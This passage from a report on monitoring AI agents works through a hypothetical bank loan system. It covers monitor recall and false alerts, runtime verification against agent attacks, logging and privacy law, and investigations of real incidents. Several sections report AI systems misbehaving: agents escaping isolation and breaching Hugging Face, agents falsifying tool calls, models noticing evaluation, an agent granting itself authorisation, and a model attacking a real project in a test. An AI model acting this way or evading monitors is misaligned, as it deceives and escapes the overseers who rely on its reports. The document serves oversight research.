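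Suppose the bank's monitor flagged 30 real failures during an earlier pilot, and reviewers found one more in a random 5% of the unflagged cases. This suggests that the monitor missed about 20 failures in total, so its estimated recall is 30/50, or 60%. But finding one failure in the sample is compatible with anything from one missed failure to about 111, which puts recall between roughly 21% and 97%. If recall is 21%, the clean month supports a bound of only about 1 in 4,200.

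Even this range covers only failures that the reviewers could recognise. If an agent hides a failure from both the monitor and the reviewers, neither count includes it. Recall for such failures could be zero, in which case no number of applications without a detected failure would put an upper limit on their rate.

### Runtime verification of several kinds of rule

Some of the researchers who checked recorded attacks against formal rules have since built a monitor that could serve as a safeguard in a safety case. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor in simulation on agents that plan military medical evacuations and supply convoys, and on one that handles personal data.

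In the main example, an agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft over the line. Each call is allowed on its own, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a medical aircraft may not carry. To detect the violation, a monitor has to track the aircraft's location, keep a record of the marking and interpret the text.

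The researchers therefore split each rule into up to three parts. A spatial monitor keeps a map of physical places and data stores, and works out whether an aircraft or a record could reach a forbidden one. A temporal monitor checks earlier events and time limits, such as whether somebody authorised the release of a record recently enough. A text monitor searches free text for listed words. Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The combined verdict is the worst of these. The system first tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the combined verdict allows it.

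The team designed nine attacks and nine harmless runs for the evacuation agent.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 | Harmless runs refused, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| A control that judges each call alone | 6 | 3 |
| Any one of the three monitors | 7 | 0 |
| Best pair | 3 | 0 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0 | 0 |

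These results understate how well the spatial and temporal monitors can work alone, because both depend on the text monitor to label protected records. With those labels supplied, the spatial monitor alone caught four attacks instead of two. Combining the monitors still helps, since no pair stopped every attack. Checking each event took about five millionths of a second on average, excluding time for the language model and the network.

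Nine attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Kekatos and colleagues calculate that no successful attacks in nine is compatible with a true success rate of up to 29.9%. They then generated 400 random variants per military setting, about half of them attacks, and the combined monitors made no mistakes. That lowers the upper bound on the rate of missed attacks to 1.8%. But the attacks all belong to seven families that the researchers designed, so the bound does not cover other kinds of attack. The variants also exposed one fault in the monitor, which at first refused all 33 harmless runs in which someone had properly authorised a new data channel.

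The monitor was also tested on agents that could try again after a refusal. A small language model with a planted malicious instruction reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. In a larger test, a simple program that did not know the release rules planned 400 evacuations. Adding the monitor reduced rule violations from 77% of evacuations to none, but it also reduced delivery of the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In the other 15%, no permitted facility was within reach, so refusing was correct.

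The most useful results for a safety case came from attacks on the monitor. Three tools could store a record without passing the spatial check, and the researchers found each one by a different accident. The agent could also grant itself the authorisation that a rule required. The researchers fixed both faults and repeated all their measurements, but they do not claim to have found every gap. They conclude that a safety claim of this kind needs correct rules, a check on every action that matters, and proof of who issued each permission.

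A bank that relied on such a monitor would have to show all of that for its own agents. It could test a ledger entry on a copy of the ledger, but it could not test how an applicant or the vendor's agent would react.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

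The proposed documentation covers the training itself, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the monitoring should run live with high recall, call an on-duty employee for priority alerts and be able to pause a run automatically. The Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, adds that the automatic pause follows if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

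That last condition would suit the loan system well. The bank's safety case could list events that would suspend it, such as an update to the vendor's agent or the discovery of a way around the gateway. The bank would then hold new offers until it had rechecked the argument.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers use a finished model, as The Indian Express points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process, required a safety review before each new stage and monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings. A bank still could not adopt a model company's safety case as its own, because the context would differ. The model company does not know which agent is allowed to open the case folder or how an incorrect income figure would affect an applicant.

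In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempts to count as incidents even if a safeguard stops them. The bank should likewise include blocked errors in its statistics. If the comparison blocked 500 wrong incomes in a month and none reached an offer, the record of offers would look perfect while the intake agent was getting much worse.

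### Evidence on systems of several agents

None of these results gives a failure rate for a group of agents in ordinary business use. Kekatos and colleagues studied one agent at a time and left combining monitors across agents to a companion paper on swarms.

OpenAI has tested its current monitors on recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack, which involved many agents. According to Diario TI, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. The result shows that monitoring could have given useful warning, but it comes from one incident that the company already knew about, and nobody has published an independent check. In the real incident, the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not switched on for the evaluation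 in which the attack began, so a safety case based on their recall would have given no assurance there.

The bank therefore has to collect its own evidence on how its four agents fail together. It cannot estimate this by multiplying their separate failure rates, because errors spread between the agents.

### Agents that may notice they are being watched

A more basic objection is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being observed. Rao and colleagues report that some models have recognised when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use. If they do, tests before release are less informative and monitoring in use matters more. But an agent might also recognise the monitoring, and then the cases the bank observes would no longer represent the cases it doesn't observe.

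An agent that behaves well because it is monitored still causes no harm if the monitor covers every application and always will. The safety case must then include continued monitoring as a condition, and the bank cannot use a good record as a reason to switch the monitor off. If the bank checks only a sample of applications, the failure rate in that sample applies to the rest only if the agent cannot tell which applications are being checked.

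According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines for training models call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work stops. Automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it from monitors. OpenAI also evaluates what it calls monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

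OpenAI has since proposed that the first industry-wide limit on more powerful models depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It can help compare models' capabilities, but it does not measure how much a monitor misses.

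## Access to the traffic across companies, regulators and privacy law

A monitor can check only the records it receives, and no company has all the records of the loan system. Suppose one model company supplies the language model for all four agents, and the bank and the identity vendor rent computers from the same cloud host. Each of these four companies has information that the others lack.

### Who holds which record

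| Company | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Messages its three agents send or receive, the case folder, the loan ledger | Steps inside the identity agent |
| Identity vendor | The identity agent's steps and the registers it searched | The rest of the application and the loan decision |
| Model company | Text sent to the model, the replies, the model version | Which application a request belongs to, and what happened after the reply |
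| Cloud host | Running machines, network faults, access to storage | Content that its customers encrypt |

Suppose a man applies to a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros with a stolen passport. The vendor's agent checks identities against two registers, one of which lists stolen passports. At 10:14, a network fault at the cloud host makes the search of the stolen-passport register time out. The agent used to treat a timeout as "not confirmed", but that morning the model company moved its customers to a new model version, which treats a timeout as if the passport were not listed. The agent returns "identity confirmed" and the bank lends the money. Two months later, the passport's owner complains.

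Until then, none of the four companies knows that anything went wrong. The bank's record shows an ordinary task and result. If the vendor kept a record of the agent's steps, it can find the timeout and the wrong conclusion, but it can't tell why an agent it had not changed behaved differently. The model company knows when it updated the model, but not that a passport check depended on it. The host has a record of a 40-second fault that affected many customers.

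The bank and the vendor can match their records by the A2A task number. The model company's log has only its own request numbers, and the host's log has only machine addresses, so an investigator would have to match those two logs to the other records by time. If the vendor deleted its record of the steps after a month, nothing would connect the fault and the update to the loan.

### What practitioners told NIST

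Participants in NIST's workshops described an "information asymmetry in monitoring". One complained of being unable to see what outside applications do with an organisation's data. Rao and colleagues found that model developers also lack information, because they do not know how people use a model unless its deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. They also cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

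According to the survey, agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. A better identifier would have helped with the stolen passport only if it changed whenever the model changed. A name like "identity agent 7" would have stayed the same after the update.

Rao and colleagues also report two legal obstacles to sharing logs. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a company may have made privacy commitments to its business customers. In the EU, consent is only one of several legal grounds for sharing personal data, so a bank may be able to rely on a legal duty or a legitimate interest instead. Privacy commitments can be harder to overcome. If the model company has promised the vendor not to keep its requests, it has no record of them to give the bank.

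Workshop participants said that some companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

### What a contract can and cannot repair

The supplier agreement under Article 25 of the AI Act could have helped the bank find the cause of the stolen-passport loan, but only if it gave the bank more than a right to see the vendor's records. It would also have had to require the vendor to record the bank's trace identifier and the exact model version with every step, and to demand matching records from its own suppliers. The vendor's log would then have contained the timeout and the new model version in the same trace.

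But a contract cannot restore deleted records or prove that the records a supplier delivers are complete. It also binds only the companies that sign it. The bank has no contract with the suppliers of the registers, for example, so it depends on the vendor to negotiate with them. A large model company may offer every customer the same terms and refuse to change them for one bank.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The paper points out that third parties often build the tools agents use, and are neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these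 will be enough. They argue that companies further down the chain also need the technical means to monitor or override an agent. A right to receive logs afterwards would not have helped the bank stop the identity agent at 10:14.

In this case, a small change to the message would have worked better than a right to access the logs. If the identity agent's result had been required to include the number of registers that responded, the bank's gateway could have held any result with "1 of 2" without the companies sharing any logs. Ordinary software would have had to fill in that field, since the model might have got it wrong.

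### The log as a second copy of the applicant's file

The bank monitors its agents partly to keep an applicant's hospital letter away from the credit agent. But if it logs full messages, it stores another copy of the letter, passport and payslip where engineers and auditors may read them. After six months, the log covers about 360,000 applications. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that when one company operates several agents, or the agents share infrastructure, information that each agent may use can be combined improperly or exposed in a single breach. A central log creates the same risk, even if the agents keep the data apart.

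The AI Act leaves personal data protection mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the log like any other file about the applicant. Three of the GDPR's principles matter most for the log.

Under **data minimisation**, the bank may log only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. It needs the recorded income because the intake agent might misread it. It does not need another copy of the passport photograph, since a hash of the file is enough to prove which image the vendor received. For a short value such as an income, the hash must also use a secret key. Otherwise anyone could hash every plausible income and find the match.

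The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, so the log could contain the label "health" instead of the hospital letter. Even that label reveals something about a named applicant, so the bank should restrict who can read it.

Under **purpose limitation**, the bank must state why it collects the data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. If the stated purpose is to detect errors in lending, the bank could compare the summary with the payslip, but it could not search the messages for people who might buy insurance. Retraining the credit agent on the log is less clear, and the bank would have to assess it separately.

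The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk for people. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such assessments assume fairly stable uses of data, whereas it is hard to specify beforehand what an agent will process and why. The bank should therefore repeat the assessment when it gives an agent a new tool or adds a field to the log.

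**Storage limitation.** The bank may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs does not justify keeping every passport for the three years of a loan. The bank could reasonably delete the full messages after six months and keep a short record of the income, risk estimate, decision and model version until the period for legal claims ends. It should store the messages outside the hash chain and put only their hashes in it, so it can delete a message without breaking the chain.

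Applicants also have a right of access to their data. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can find out when and why a bank consulted their data. A bank that logs more therefore has more records to search and explain when an applicant asks.

These principles are general, and guidance on AI does not always cover logs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a deployer may have to assess whether the developer trained a model lawfully if the model retains personal data. That could give the bank another reason to ask the model company for information, but it does not establish how long the bank should keep a message between two agents.

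### Confidentiality and interception

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit outsiders from tapping or storing communications on public networks and services without the users' consent. A bank that logs messages its own agents send and receive is a party to them, so its legal position is much stronger than an outsider's. The directive also lets national law authorise recordings made in the course of lawful business as evidence of a transaction. But national rules differ, and some messages include the words of an applicant or a loan officer, so the bank should tell applicants and loan officers about the recording.

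Its position would be much weaker if it tried to capture the identity agent's exchanges with the registers, because it is not a party to them. It should get those records from the vendor instead. In the United States, federal law generally allows a party to a communication to record it, but California and some other states require all parties' consent to record certain confidential communications.

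Even lawfully recorded messages may be confidential. Banking secrecy can limit what the bank shows outsiders, and the vendor may treat its agent's instructions as a trade secret. If the bank sends its log to an outside monitoring company, it also needs a data-processing contract that limits what the company may do with the log.

### What each privacy remedy hides

Every way of protecting the applicant in the log also hides some failures.

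| Remedy | What the bank can still find | What it can no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| Redact names, incomes and health details before storage | An offer without an identity check | The misread payslip |
| Keep only times, senders, receivers and sizes | Messages that circulate between agents, a 40-page note | The misread payslip, health details in a note |
| Replace names with a new pseudonym for each application | Errors within one application | One stolen passport behind five applications |
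| Seal full messages until an incident | The cause of a known failure | A failure that nobody has noticed |

Redaction can also fail to protect people. Software that looks for names and account numbers may overlook sensitive content in ordinary language, as Rao and colleagues note when discussing a study of chatbot conversations. It may also overlook a phrase such as "Ward 4B".

If the bank uses the same pseudonym for a person every time, it can find repeated use of a passport, but it also builds up a history that is easier to link to that person. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. If 2,000 applications are spread evenly over a day, only one or two arrive each minute, so someone who knows roughly when a neighbour applied could probably pick out her record. The log also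 remains personal data under the GDPR because the bank can link the pseudonyms to names.

Sealed storage preserves the most evidence. The bank encrypts the full messages and splits the key between, for example, its data protection officer and its head of risk, so that neither can open the messages alone. But if the intake agent mistakes annual bonuses for monthly pay, the error may never lead to an alert or complaint that gives them a reason to open the messages.

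The bank can reduce this problem by having software compare the summary with the payslip and apply the path rules before sealing and storing each message. The bank would also need permission to open a small random sample, because without one it could not estimate how many failures the checks miss. This combination seems better than any of the four remedies alone, although a fault the software does not recognise could still go unnoticed if it affected only a few applicants.

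### What a regulator could see

Periodic reports are the easiest kind of access to organise, but the company chooses what goes into them. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, a KSL news report, describes how METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with internal data it could access for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the risk report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was accelerating. This case concerned research speed, not agents in a regulated business, but a supervisor who reads only a bank's monitoring report would also struggle to tell whether it understates a problem.

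A regulator with access on request can check such a report. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national authorities can demand full access to documentation and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. Article 21 of the AI Act also lets them request the automatic logs that a provider controls. In the loan system, the bank's financial supervisor could ask for every trace in which an applicant from a particular country was refused.

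The supervisor would still depend on the bank's ability to find those traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Those transcripts were found only when staff assembled records for METR, seven months after the incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

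### The argument for ongoing visibility

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that regulators need more than reports and occasional requests. The argument has four steps:

1. Many risks appear only where an agent is in use, and they change as it adapts or takes on new tasks.
2. The AI Act relies largely on information that companies provide before they put a system on the market. They can usually meet their duties to update it with periodic reports.
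3. Authorities may therefore have information that was accurate when they received it but does not cover the agent's most important effects.
4. They should instead maintain ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice.

The second step understates the Act's duties after release, which include post-market monitoring and incident reports. But the monitoring data stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it or a serious incident occurs, so the third step still holds. The fourth is less certain because Gardhouse and colleagues do not specify whether "visibility" means a monthly count of errors, a live copy of every message, or something in between. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act, because no single company can see how agents from different companies interact.

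Regulators' limited capacity is an obstacle, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge. In late 2025, the AI Office had 125 staff for all its work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the Act, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority. The AI Office pays senior technical staff the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If 100 officials each read 500 messages a day, they would read half of this one bank's traffic. A live copy would therefore be useful to regulators only if they had software to search it.

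Companies may also object that the traffic contains trade secrets. This is a stronger argument against publication than against access by a regulator, because the AI Act requires authorities to keep such information confidential. But every additional copy can leak, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that security weaknesses at the AI Office could expose companies if it receives privileged access to their models.

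Surveillance is a stronger objection. A live copy of the traffic would give a public authority the incomes, debts and documents of everyone who applies for a loan. Other parts of government, such as the tax office, might want to use the data too. Applicants would have little choice if every bank had to send it. Removing their names would not be enough to protect them, since times and amounts can identify them.

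A supervisor can get most of what it needs without the sealed traces. The bank could send a daily count of applications, offers held because the income did not match, identity results the vendor later reversed, and refusals by group, and report any change of model version. If the number of mismatches doubled after an update, the supervisor could then ask for the traces. These counts would not identify the translator whose income three agents reduced by 10% each, because nobody had thought to count repeated deductions. Daily counts therefore work for known failures, but regulators need another way to discover new ones.

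### What outside investigators can learn

An independent investigation is one such way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and have outsiders lead or closely review investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants investigators to find out what caused the behaviour and how training produced it. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

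METR soon had a chance to try this when it and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face. They had unusually broad access at OpenAI, but less than METR had asked for.

| Access METR called for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
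| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

After reading the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, METR concluded that their main goal was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. This corrected an earlier article in The Decoder, which had described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR could not have identified the goal from a list of the agents' actions alone.

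The investigation also depended on who selected the records. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and received about 285 transcripts that the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They returned twice, for six days in total, and on the last visit received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They revised their findings substantially. To test how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. A bank's supervisor could run the same test on the traces it receives.

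Full transcripts still had limits. METR estimates that agents falsified tool calls in about 7% of them, though all the cases it found were small tests. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

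An investigator can learn more by running the model as well as reading the transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by AISI in which the model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted one run from a point partway through its transcript. Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. However, according to Kumari, AISI noted that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code that programs rely on) in simulated tests. For the stolen passport, an investigator could replay the timeout with the old and new model versions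 if the model company still had the old one.

The terms of access determine how much the public learns. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions.

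Other reviews give outsiders much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could not compare the report with the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

Confidential data can also leak from the investigators who receive it. METR's *Our approach to security* (2026) describes network isolation, narrow access rights and barriers that keep sensitive information from staff who don't need it. An investigator who opened the bank's sealed traces would need similar protections, and data protection law would also apply to the investigator's copies.

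The main records in the Hugging Face investigation all came from OpenAI, which ran the agents and had their transcripts. In the stolen passport case, an investigator with access only to the bank's records would find an ordinary identity task with the result "identity confirmed". A law that gives investigators access after an incident would therefore also have to cover the bank's suppliers, and require them to keep their records long enough for investigators to request them.

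## The cost of monitoring and the limits of human review

Even if the bank obtains every record it needs from its suppliers, it still has to store the messages, check them by machine, make applicants wait during the checks, and pay people to review the alerts. The estimates below are for the loan system's 100,000 messages a day. They use round-number assumptions, which a real bank would replace with its own figures.

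### Storing, checking and waiting

If an average message takes up 10 kilobytes and the documents in one application take up 5 megabytes, the bank stores 11 gigabytes a day, or about 2,000 gigabytes over six months. At 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping six months of data costs about $50 a month. If making the text searchable costs another $3 per gigabyte, storage comes to about $5 a day.

For the machine check, assume that a second language model reads 2,000 tokens per message (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and writes a 50-token verdict. What it reads includes the bank's rules, the message and part of the trace. Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At that price, the checks would cost $225 a day, or about 11 cents per application. A model at ten times the price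 would cost $2,250 a day.

A trained classifier can be far cheaper. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared ways of sorting chatbots' refusals into categories. At the time, a small classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 items and GPT-4o about $10. The classifier and the best language model each agreed with the majority of human raters only about 52% of the time. A bank would need many labelled examples to train such a classifier, but lending violations are rare.

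The checks also take time. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed a small open model on Nvidia's B300 chip at 2.15 milliseconds per token for a single user. They are designing a rival chip, so they have an interest in making the B300 look slow. At that speed, a 50-token verdict takes 0.11 seconds, and 50 verdicts in a row add about 5 seconds to an application, not counting the time the model needs to read each message. Waiting for a person to clear an alert takes much longer.

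### One violation in 10,000 messages

Suppose 10 of the day's 100,000 messages contain a violation. With 95% recall, the monitor flags 9.5 of them on average. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless messages. Reviewers get about 1,010 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are violations. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 84 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate on alerts for six hours a day, the bank needs 14 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends.

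| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day | Applications with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours | 790 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 9 hours | 98 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% | 1.6 hours | 10 |

The last column assumes that false alerts occur independently across the 50 messages in an application. If 1% of messages trigger a false alert, the chance of at least one in an application is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If the bank holds every flagged application, about 790 of the day's 2,000 applicants wait for a reviewer because of a false alert.

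Half the alerts are real when the false-positive rate is about equal to the recall multiplied by the share of messages with a violation, which here is 0.95 × 1/10,000, or 0.0095%. Alerts therefore become less reliable as the agents improve. If the bank improved its agents until only one message a day contained a violation, the share of real alerts at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would fall from 49% to 9%.

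A false-alert rate of 1% per message is not especially pessimistic. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on recorded attacks flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. If each run had 50 messages and false alerts were independent, that would correspond to about 0.7% of messages.

With reviewers at $50 an hour, the daily costs compare as follows.

| Cost | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
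|---|---|---|
| Storage | $5 | $5 |
| Machine checks | $225 | $225 |
| Human review | $4,200 | $80 |
| Delay | 5 seconds per application; 790 held by false alerts | 5 seconds per application; 10 held by false alerts |
| Total per application, without delay | $2.22 | $0.16 |

Human review makes up about 95% of the cost at the higher false-positive rate, while machine checks cost more than review at the lower rate. The two cost the same at a false-positive rate of about 0.045%. Even $2.22 is small compared with a loan of 8,000 euros. It would be harder to find 14 people a day who stay attentive when more than 99% of what they read is a false alarm than to cover this cost.

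### Whether full logging is impractical

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents, much like the loan system, verify new clients' identities and retrieve their credit histories. They argue, without giving a figure, that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, the cost of retaining and processing the records "becomes impractical".

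Such a log would hold much more than the 100,000 messages. If the agents call their language model five times for each message, and each call contains 10,000 tokens (about 40 kilobytes), the calls add 20 gigabytes of text a day. At the prices above, the cost of storage rises from $5 to about $70 a day, which a bank of this size can afford.

To process all of those calls in full, the second model would have to read 5 billion tokens a day at a cost of $5,000, more than the bank pays its reviewers. But most of each call repeats earlier text. If only 500 tokens in each call are new, reading just those would cost $250 a day. So in this case the claim is wrong about retention, and right about processing only if the bank pays to have the same text read repeatedly. Srikumar and Nguyen also object that several companies hold the records and do not share them, a problem that more money for storage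 would not solve.

### Where the overhead figure comes from

Srikumar and Nguyen write that real-time classifiers can increase the cost of running a model by over 20%. This overhead grows in proportion to traffic, so their statement that it "quickly compounds" for a bank with thousands of clients is inaccurate.

The figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which measured an overhead of 23.7%. Its classifiers screened users' prompts and a model's answers to block help with chemical weapons, but did not screen messages between business agents.

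Srikumar and Nguyen also mention a newer figure of about 1%, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reached that figure. It first replaced the old design with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, which was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. It then added a lighter classifier as a first stage, so that only about 10% of the traffic reached the heavier one. Finally, it used a probe as the first stage. The final system used a fortieth as much compute as running the heavier classifier on all traffic.

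A bank that rents its model usually cannot use such a probe, so the intermediate design is a better guide. In that design, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per message, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. That would cut the bank's $225 to about $98, which is a small saving compared with the $4,200 for review.

The fall in false alarms would matter more to the bank. According to Anthropic, the first system increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, and the new one refuses 0.05% of them. At that rate, the bank would have about 50 false alerts a day, which would take five hours to review. But Anthropic's classifiers detect a narrow range of dangerous content, and lending violations take many more forms, so the bank cannot assume it would do as well.

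### What is known about tired reviewers

Srikumar and Nguyen also report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch a company's networks for attacks, experience burnout. That figure matches *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a survey of 468 full-time analysts in the United States that began in December 2021. It was run by Tines, which sells software that automates analysts' work. In the survey, 47.6% of analysts felt very burned out and 23.7% felt somewhat burned out. A newer Tines survey, described in Security Boulevard's *Survey*, found burnout among 76% of 1,813 IT and security professionals worldwide. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

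Neither figure shows that alerts cause burnout. In the older survey, only 7.3% of analysts said their biggest daily challenge was too many alerts, though 36.8% listed high false-positive rates among their main frustrations. In the newer survey, 39% of respondents attributed burnout to heavy workloads.

Workload figures are more useful for planning the bank's team. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute study in which the average organisation had seven people to manage 4,330 alerts a day. They investigated 37%, or about 229 alerts per person, which allows about two minutes for each alert in an eight-hour day. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that 4,500 daily alerts would need nearly 94 analysts if each alert got ten minutes. Companies with an interest in AI-assisted security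 work paid for both publications. Anyone can check the SANS arithmetic, but the 37% depends on the survey.

Two minutes is too short for many lending alerts. As Srikumar and Nguyen point out, a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of the field as well as practice in sorting alerts. If the average review took 15 minutes instead of five, total review time would rise from 84 hours to 252.

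### What each way of saving work leaves unseen

Network security teams have long recorded only a fraction of their traffic, for example one packet in 1,000. At that rate the bank would check 100 messages a day and come across a violation about once every 100 days. It would also rarely see two related messages together, since the chance of drawing any two particular messages is one in a million. The bank should therefore sample whole applications.

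A random 1% sample of applications has only a 33% chance of including any of the 40 borrowers whose annual bonuses the intake agent read as monthly pay. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often common errors occur, but it doesn't stop a mistaken offer to a borrower outside the sample.

The bank could check only high-risk actions, such as the final offer and the requests to outside companies. If that meant checking five messages per application, false alerts would fall to about 100 a day at a false-positive rate of 1%. But saving a summary in the case folder looks low-risk, so the misread payslip would go unchecked.

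Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for riskier deployments, which makes sense when a company compares an agent that summarises meetings with one that checks loans. It works less well within the loan system, where the bank has to predict which messages matter, because they also argue that monitoring exists for the failures nobody can predict. The saving from monitoring low-risk agents less may also shrink. They report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

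In other work for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, Srikumar and others suggest that failures become subtler and more likely to cascade as agents gain freedom to choose tools and keep memories. If they are right, the bank would do better to restrict its agents first and then decide which messages it can leave unchecked.

**Graded alerts.** The bank can rank its alerts and match the response to the grade, as Singapore's framework suggests. If the top 100 of the 1,010 alerts contain eight of the 9.5 real violations, reviewing only those 100 takes about eight hours a day instead of 84. The other 910 alerts contain the remaining 1.5 violations, which will be missed if nobody reads the lower grades. Errors that look ordinary, such as a plausible but wrong income, would probably be ranked low every time. Reviewing a small random sample from the bottom of the list would show whether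 the ranking works.

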